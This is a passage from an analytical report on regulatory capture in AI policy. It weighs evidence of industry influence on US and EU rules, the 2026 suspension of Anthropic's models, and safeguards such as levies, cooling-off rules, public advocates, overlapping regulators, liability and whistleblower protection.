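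Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one but not all for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They then talked through the disagreements. For example, one of them had counted a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, and they dropped that label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Researchers often settle labels this way, but another pair could have ended up with a total far from 249.

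A more basic problem is that Birhane and colleagues count a mechanism of capture whether or not policy changed, so failed lobbying against a bill adds as much to their total as successful lobbying. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was "elusion of law", in which companies ignore or misread existing laws on subjects such as copyright and privacy. Breaking copyright law doesn't by itself mean that a company has captured its regulator. Birhane and colleagues reply that if officials tolerate violations for long enough, the companies' practice effectively becomes law. That could be capture, but the evidence would be in enforcement records rather than in news reports of the violations.

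News coverage can also miss influence, since private meetings seldom reach reporters. The count may therefore overstate capture while understating attempts at it. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, says they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The paper nevertheless recommends that policymakers treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than its count can support.

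### Senators, witnesses and Brussels lobbyists

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In 15 hours of testimony, she identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies promote American values against China's.

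Her best evidence concerns AI's claimed benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

The evidence that senators got the idea of AI's inevitability from industry is weaker. Leach notes that William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third, so Booker didn't get it from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal said in 2023 that he didn't think a pause in AI development would happen. Leach takes this to mean that Blumenthal believed AI was unstoppable, but Blumenthal may only have been predicting what the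 companies would do.

Leach writes that ten of 16 participants came from the technology industry, but also that 21 people testified, which would put the industry's share just under half. She lists Yoshua Bengio partly as an industry witness, though he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. She also coded the testimony alone, so there is no second reader's coding to compare with hers.

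In September 2023 Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed that an independent body license advanced AI. This counts against the idea that the hearings persuaded the senators to leave the industry alone. The industry may still have influenced them, since Altman had asked for licences at the first hearing. But several academics also wanted strong oversight, so we can't tell from the hearings whose advice mattered.

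For the EU's AI Act, the evidence consists mostly of counts of meetings and documents from lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained documents that it says show companies weakening safety duties and winning exemptions through "years of direct pressure". Birhane and colleagues quote this conclusion and cite research by Gorwa and colleagues, which used freedom of information requests to identify tactics such as building coalitions. These documents are good evidence of what companies asked for. But the Act placed binding duties on general-purpose models despite the companies' opposition, and a list of their successes doesn't show how often they failed. The study of American public comments, which found that businesses cite less evidence than most other organisations, couldn't measure effects on policy either.

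### Officials who act against the companies

A captured government would be unlikely to issue the order that Anthropic received from the US government on 12 June 2026. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

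Amazon helped to set off the order by reporting a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's main backers, so it is unlikely to have been trying to sabotage a rival.

Anthropic had already given the government an early look at the model under a testing scheme that was supposed to be voluntary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asked how voluntary such a scheme could be if export controls might follow. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman said extensive testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

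According to EFF, a digital rights group, the administration had earlier imposed sanctions on Anthropic because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. If EFF is right, the government punished a company for keeping a safeguard, so action against a developer isn't always in the public interest.

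Congress may add to the pressure. Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, incoming Democratic committee leaders promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the White House's ties to the industry. Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. These are mostly promises so far, and Democrats have their own reasons to embarrass the administration, but they wouldn't be making such promises if the industry had captured both parties.

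### Private deals in place of public rules

The June order is strong evidence that Anthropic doesn't control the federal government, and the request to OpenAI suggests that the leading developers as a group don't either. How the dispute ended is less reassuring.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter, obtained by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and report malicious activity. These may be sensible duties, but they apply to one company, and the public had no chance to comment on them.

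Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, also found no sign of a reasoned or transparent process. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

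Suppose the government suspends models from two developers because of similar flaws, and lifts one suspension after four days and the other after 18. Unless the government has published a rule for which flaws justify a suspension, outsiders can't tell whether the 14 extra days reflect greater danger or a worse relationship with the White House.

Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said that Commerce had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its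 trade blacklist in November 2026, weeks after the newspaper drew attention to the company. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

If the lawyers' call changed the course of the investigation, and that change let restricted chips reach China, the case would be closer to capture than anything the developers are known to have done. Nobody has yet shown that either happened. But officials who can suspend one company's product by letter can also quietly spare another's, which favours companies with good access to them.

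Influence can also run from government to industry. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians gain by threatening an industry with costly rules and then backing down in return for support. There is no evidence that officials demanded anything improper from Anthropic, but private negotiations would make such a demand hard to detect.

Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* suggests that the suspension may have helped Anthropic by setting a precedent for licences, and predicts that the company would then propose licensing before release. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, the critics of Anthropic who wrote the article, still called the order "nothing to celebrate", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

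The prediction has had mixed results. Anthropic's draft bill in October would have made it harder for the government to block a model. In November, Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, according to the Axios story in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The theory is also difficult to test. If it holds that Anthropic benefits both from being left alone and from losing its best products for nearly three weeks, no event could count against it.

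### Accusing a competitor of capture

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture for more than a year. In October 2025 he said it had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he said that a proposed industry regulator would become "pure regulatory capture". He repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay, which asked for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Sacks objected that big laboratories can absorb the cost of these requirements, while businesses that make many small custom models can't.

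The objection would be serious if a law covered those small models, but the main bills so far exempt most of them. According to the Axios story, safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Exempting them therefore carries a risk that someone who only wants to avoid capture could easily overlook.

Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture. Their examples include 2023 accusations by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. All three had a commercial interest in keeping open models free of heavy rules. Andreessen Horowitz has since become a main donor to Leading the Future.

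The accusation of capture is a useful lobbying tool because it lets a company oppose a rule while appearing to defend the public against big business. The company only has to point out that a large competitor supports the rule, which will be true of almost any rule that passes, and doesn't have to argue that the rule would do harm. If the accusation defeats the bill, the law stays as it was, so a company that prefers no regulation doesn't need to propose an alternative.

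Suppose an audit rule would prevent harm worth 100 a year and cost 20 a year. A company that doesn't want audits persuades legislators to drop the rule by claiming it is a plot by the company's rivals. The company's influence has left the public 80 a year worse off. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this is capture, and an accusation of capture caused it.

An accusation of capture can be true even if the accuser stands to gain from it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because it would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. It therefore helps to ask what a company would have to change if the rule it supports became law. A duty to publish a safety framework would change little for a developer that already publishes one, but a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days before using each new model to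 build the next would change a good deal.

Critics outside the industry who distrust the AI companies can still reach opposite conclusions. Karpf doesn't want Amodei to decide the pace of AI, but he thinks the present race between unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, so he favors rules that others write. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word when big business is the "father of the regulations". He has a point if the word implies taking over an agency that others created, but Congress hasn't yet passed any of the regulations in question.

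### The cases against the standard of proof

None of the cases below clearly meets all three steps of Carpenter's standard of proof. "Partly" means the evidence points that way but another explanation remains plausible.

| Case | Is there a public interest we can check? | Did policy shift towards the industry? | Did the industry cause the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, amendments of August 2024 | Partly: nobody has measured what the dropped provisions would have prevented | Yes | Yes: Anthropic's letter matches many of the changes |
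| SB 1047, veto | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | Not shown: the governor had reasons of his own |
| New York's RAISE Act, final rewrite | Yes: the first version banned unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Partly: companies lobbied, but matching California's law was also a reason |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Partly: its value depends on the laws it would have displaced | No: the Senate removed it | No shift to explain |
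| Strict rules that shut out small developers | Yes: the number and size of new competitors | No: most laws and bills spare small developers | No shift to explain |
| EU delay to duties for high-risk AI | Yes: the Act's original dates | Yes | Partly: companies asked for a delay, but the standards were late |
| EU code of practice, treatment of discrimination | Disputed: the Act supports two readings | Yes, between the first and third drafts | Not shown: nobody has matched company comments to the new text |
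| EU technical standards for high-risk AI | Not yet: the Act doesn't define "acceptable" risk | Too early: the committee hasn't finished | Too early |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Yes: whether dangerous models would stay on sale | No: Congress hasn't adopted it | Intent is clear, but there is no result |
| White House accord, company-chosen auditors | Partly: auditors' reports could be checked against later incidents | Not shown: the accord replaced no binding duty | Not shown |
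| Illinois audits | Yes: whether auditors find real violations | Too early: audits begin in 2028 | Too early |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Yes: whether they report what they find | No: this is a company's decision, not public policy | No shift to explain |
| CAISI's reduced publication of test results | Partly: the public value of each report is unclear | Partly: silence would suit some developers | Not shown: White House control is an equally good explanation |
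| UK AISI | Yes: accurate and public findings | No: it published results that embarrassed developers | No shift to explain |
| Nvidia's chip sales to China | Disputed: officials disagree about the security risk | Yes | Partly: Nvidia lobbied for months, but the administration had its own aims |

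## Safeguards against capture and how well they work

Governments can guard against capture without first proving that it has happened. But every safeguard misses some kinds of influence, and most leave the regulator with less money or expertise. AI rules are too new to show which safeguards work, so the evidence comes mainly from the regulation of banks, power stations and drug companies. Wei and colleagues call their list of remedies preliminary, and many of their interviewees doubted that any targeted measure would stop cultural capture.

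### Technical staff, computers and pay

A regulator with its own testers and computers relies less on what companies choose to tell it, but it has to be able to hire the testers. In Mexico, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi randomly varied the salary offered for the same government jobs (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013). Recruitment sites that offered 5,000 pesos a month instead of 3,750 attracted more able applicants, who were no less committed to public service. But the jobs were in local development, where the government wasn't competing with employers who pay several times as much.

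Higher pay has less effect on what officials believe. American bank regulators have been able to pay above the ordinary federal pay scale since 1989, yet many still came to share the banks' outlook before the 2007 financial crisis.

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have given CAISI similar freedom over pay. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Fifty testers costing $400,000 each would use a fifth of that. The draft would also have given legal status to a shared pool of computers and data for researchers and government bodies. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026,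 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Companies can fill the gap by paying for government staff. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said some government posts have no public funding or need outside money. A former congressional staffer thought technical staff made offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation, which could reflect better judgement, industry influence or both. The June draft would have required outside fellows working on AI to certify that they wouldn't perform inherently governmental functions. This would have stopped them from making official decisions but not from advising the people who do.

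### Money that companies can't withdraw

A compulsory levy removes the threat that a company will stop paying after a bad report. If six developers each spent $10 billion a year on AI, a 0.1% levy would raise $60 million a year. American nuclear plants fund most of their regulator's budget through compulsory fees.

A levy protects a regulator from capture only if companies can't choose who collects it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking agency, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. Washington Mutual paid up to 15% of those fees. Banks could move to another agency by changing their type of licence, and Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office's supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual failed the next year, and Senate investigators found that the Office had recorded hundreds of serious deficiencies at the bank but had done little to make it correct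 them.

Fees can also come with conditions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration in return for target dates for reviews, on terms the agency negotiates with industry before Congress renews them every five years. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Agency staff disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, the deadlines caused the harm, and the agency could have collected the same money without them.

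The June draft would have let CAISI charge fees to large developers and to the private verifiers that check them. Funding a regulator through general taxation avoids dependence on industry, but makes it depend on a legislature that may itself take the industry's money.

### Cooling-off periods and shareholdings

Cooling-off rules are meant to stop officials from trading favours for jobs and former officials from selling access to their old colleagues. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying largely for the connection.

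This favours a narrow rule that bans contact with former colleagues but lets people take the job. Even narrow rules have drawbacks. US officials face tighter limits after leaving government if their salary exceeds a certain level. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, examined federal payroll records and found an unusual number of salaries just below that level. In agencies with broad regulatory powers, some officials seemed to give up pay to avoid the limits. A generous pay scale for AI testers could put their salaries above the same level.

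A ban on officials holding shares in developers is easier to justify, because it does not restrict their future careers. US tax law lets officials who must sell an asset delay the tax on their gains if they reinvest in broad funds or government bonds. This helps little with unlisted shares that have no ready buyer.

The FRONTIER Act's safeguards apply mainly to private verifiers. Licensed verifiers would have to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. The summary mentions no new cooling-off rule for the officials who would license the verifiers. Existing ethics rules would apply to those officials, but one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said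 that ethics offices review AI conflicts less rigorously than conflicts in older fields, because the offices don't know what jobs at AI companies involve.

### Public records of meetings and drafts

Registers of meetings make private lobbying visible. The public knows how heavily industry dominated senior European Commission members' meetings on AI in 2023 only because the Commission keeps one. But disclosure doesn't correct such an imbalance, and most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency alone would do much. One had attended dinners that went right up to the limits on gifts. Another was more hopeful, citing the US laws on lobbying and on agents of foreign governments as transparency rules that officials strictly enforce.

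Openness can also discourage useful discussion. Since 1976, members of American regulatory commissions have had to deliberate in public whenever enough of them meet to make a decision. Critics have long complained that commissioners responded by avoiding meetings and communicating through their staff. AI regulators would do better to record officials' contacts with outsiders and keep internal discussions private.

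Publishing each draft beside the comments companies sent would cost little and would help most with the hardest part of proving capture, showing who caused a change. It would show, for example, whether any developer had asked for assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination to become optional in the EU's code of practice. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to publish its proposed rules and invite comments, as American agencies normally do. But comments would begin only after officials had written a proposal, and one of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees thought the stage before that mattered most.

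### Paying someone to argue for the public

Publishing a document doesn't help if nobody has time to read it. The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which they call tripartism. The state brings a public-interest group into the relationship between the regulator and the company, and gives it three rights:

- to see all the information the regulator has;
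- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- to sue or prosecute under the same conditions as the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite want to keep cooperation between regulators and companies, because a regulator that trusts a well-behaved company can save both of them trouble. Capture happens when the regulator stays friendly after the company has stopped behaving well. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer $10 million. If only one official reviews the file, the developer needs to win over just that official, but if a campaign group can read it too, the developer must also win over the group or face a lawsuit.

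The developer could capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that the seat should be contestable, so that a rival group could expose a compromised one and replace it. A group might also be so hostile that it blocks sensible compromises. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this risk, and think a group that has to live with the results of its decisions will become more reasonable.

American electricity regulation offers the closest test of such safeguards. Most states have a publicly funded advocate who argues for consumers when utilities ask for higher prices. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, 2014) found that commissions tended to allow utilities lower returns in states with an advocate, but those states may already have been friendlier to consumers. California also makes utilities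 reimburse outside groups that contribute substantially to a decision. This lets groups with little money take part, but it favours arguments that the commission was willing to accept.

AI has no equivalent with all three rights. The EU's AI Act creates an advisory forum that includes industry and civil society, and a panel of scientists independent of AI providers. The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but it can't prosecute anyone.

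Choosing the group would also be harder for AI. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills, but people who worry about AI disagree about whether catastrophe, discrimination or unemployment matters most. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns in a paper that industry proposals aimed at catastrophic risk may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A single advocate for the public might miss them too, so a state would probably need to fund several.

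### More than one overseer

If several authorities can act against a company, it has to capture all of them to be safe. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found unusually good evidence on this in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Many American state banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. A single examiner's ratings would not have revealed the states' leniency.

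Here the states were more lenient, so state oversight isn't automatically tougher. In mortgage lending, the states were stricter. After a federal agency exempted national banks from state laws against predatory loans, those banks made more risky mortgages in the states that had such laws, according to *Partial Deregulation and Competition* by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (2019). Overlapping oversight helps because nobody knows in advance which overseer will be weak.

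Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises Anthropic's draft bill because it would concentrate power in one department of a fairly friendly administration. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

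Fiefia's own bill shows that states aren't fully independent of Washington. It would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers, and it passed a House committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so the administration's opposition didn't hurt him with Republican voters.

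Overlapping regulation burdens companies. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, complained at the December panel that some online safety laws require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to do them. He said small businesses would suffer most.

In a compromise that gets little attention, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Even the bill as introduced, which would ban new state duties, includes these powers. As many as 51 enforcers could then hold companies to the same set of rules. If the Commerce Department went easy on a developer, a state could still sue the developer, though only for breaking federal rules. Democrats won five more attorney general's offices in November, as Lau and colleagues note, so some states would probably use the power to sue.

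### Access by right, and protection for insiders

Testers with a legal right of access don't have to worry about being invited back. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the owner can't turn them away. The commission also limits how long inspectors stay at one site, because those who see the same people every day may come to identify with them. This can happen even where access is secure. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve commissioned a confidential review of its bank supervision. The review, led by the finance professor David Beim, found examiners excessively deferential to the banks where they worked.

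Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could see a top-tier developer's unredacted records at any time, a right closer to the EU AI Office's powers than to CAISI's voluntary agreements. This access increases the risk of leaks and, in the United States, raises a constitutional question. According to thezvi, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the access clause in Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act's but still conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

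Giving outside testers access also achieves little unless someone can act on what they find. Miranda Bogen, who worked on responsible AI at Meta before founding the Center for Democracy & Technology's AI Governance Lab, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

An employee may know about a discarded test that no inspector would think to ask for. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% elsewhere. Most of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs or had their duties cut.

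| Law or bill | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force; covers certain employees who report dangers |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |
| Utah's HB 286 | A right to sue; the bill died |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Includes protections, and leaves state whistleblower laws in place |

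The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under the FRONTIER Act, an employee could report incidents confidentially to the regulator through the channel open to the public, but the bill wouldn't protect her job if the company found out. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Anthropic's reply, which thezvi reprints, describe Anthropic's version.

None of these proposals is known to offer a reward. Rewards might matter less in AI than in health care, since many AI employees already earn a great deal. But a damaging report could cut the value of an employee's shares, a loss that job protection wouldn't cover. Rewards would also encourage some weak or malicious reports, which officials would have to investigate.

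### Leaving it to the courts

Courts are harder to capture than agencies in some respects. A judge usually sees a company only once, the jury disbands after the trial, and the plaintiff's lawyer is paid to oppose the company and examine its documents.

Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works better than liability when officials know more about the risk than companies do, when companies couldn't pay for the harm, and when victims are unlikely to sue. Developers generally know more than officials about their models, which favours liability. The other two conditions favour regulation, at least for the gravest harms.

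Suppose a $300 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, saving the public $500 million on average. A developer worth $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion, so the precaution would save it only $100 million on average, and a developer that thinks only of its finances won't take it. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers might refuse to cover a risk they can't price. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages in smaller cases when the accident could easily have been a catastrophe. A developer would then pay for large risks while it was still solvent, though juries would have to estimate how close a disaster had come.

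Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act keep generally applicable law, and Anthropic says its draft also preserves liability under state common law, the law judges have built up through past cases. The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence. Lobbying can still weaken liability, because a legislature can shield companies from it, as the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have done for certified developers.

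### Rules that leave little to negotiate

Simple rules leave fewer decisions in which a company can persuade an official. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, compared two measures of banks' safety. The measure in international rules divided a bank's capital by its assets weighted by risk, often using the bank's own models. A simpler ratio divided capital by total assets. Among about 100 large banks, the simpler ratio in 2006 better distinguished those that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived.

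Companies adapt to a simple ratio, which weakens it. If a bank must hold the same capital against a government bond as against a risky loan, it has a reason to choose the loan. A cap on training computation would likewise push developers towards more efficient methods, until a model below the cap could do what the cap was meant to prevent.

The FRONTIER Act has a simple rule for whom it covers but a very flexible standard for what is safe. Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could argue indefinitely about both the benefits and the risk, including how much value to assign to cures its model might help find.

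Even the simple thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending favour the industry in one respect. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the regulator raise them but not lower them. Raising them protects smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. But a company that wants a narrower law needs to persuade one official, while a campaigner who wants a broader one needs an act of Congress.

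### Where the safeguards conflict

Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would need to be both independent and competent, but such people are hard to find because few have worked on frontier models outside a developer. If 500 people could do the work and 400 of them had recently worked for a developer, barring those 400 would leave 100 to staff every verifier and government institute. Allowing past employment but banning shareholdings and contact with a former employer would keep most of the 400 available.

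Keeping regulators at a distance from companies has a similar drawback. Regularly moving inspectors between companies prevents friendships, but with each move the regulator loses knowledge of a particular company's systems. Moving AI evaluators between developers would spread what they learn, so developers would fear for their trade secrets.

Power is the hardest trade-off, because an agency strong enough to stop a dangerous model is also worth capturing. Bullock's worry about a president abusing the shutdown power extends to rulemaking. The FRONTIER Act gives both powers to the Commerce Department, and the secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules. It limits the shutdown power in several ways:

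- a provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary makes a fresh finding;
- the secretary must give reasons in writing and state what would end the order;
- the developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court;
- Congress receives every order.

Anthropic's draft would instead make the department persuade a judge first. If a hearing took 20 days, a safe model would lose 20 days of sales under the FRONTIER Act, while a dangerous one could stay in use for that long under Anthropic's draft.

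### Fear of capture as a reason to regulate less

Some critics conclude that governments should create fewer rules and agencies that companies could capture. Dean Ball makes this case against a central AI regulator, and *Law Proofing the Future* makes it against new AI statutes in general. The argument has force because no safeguard is reliable and regulation is hard to remove once companies benefit from it.

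Whether a rule open to capture is worth having depends on how likely strong capture is and how much harm it does. The testing rule in the earlier example is worth 70 to the public without capture, 20 under weak capture and minus 20 under strong capture. Even if some capture were certain, the rule would still be worth having unless strong capture was more likely than weak. If strong capture instead produced a lasting monopoly that cost the public 200, the rule would be a mistake once the chance of strong capture exceeded about 9%. Critics who fear monopoly and critics who expect diluted tests can therefore reach opposite conclusions by the same reasoning.

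The main reply is that industry influence can also prevent regulation, and a company that blocks every rule has no need to capture a regulator. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that state legislators have been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress has stalled. The reply can't settle the question alone, because legislatures also fail to act when they are divided or think a rule is unwise.

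Ramzanali and Lenhart give a better reason to doubt that less regulation would mean less capture. They argue that governments without a suitable law stretch old ones written for other purposes, and call the accumulated result "regulatory debt". They want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection. There would be more to gain from capturing such an agency than from capturing any that exists now. But the lack of a suitable statute didn't keep officials out of the industry in June, when they suspended Anthropic's models and then settled the matter in private.
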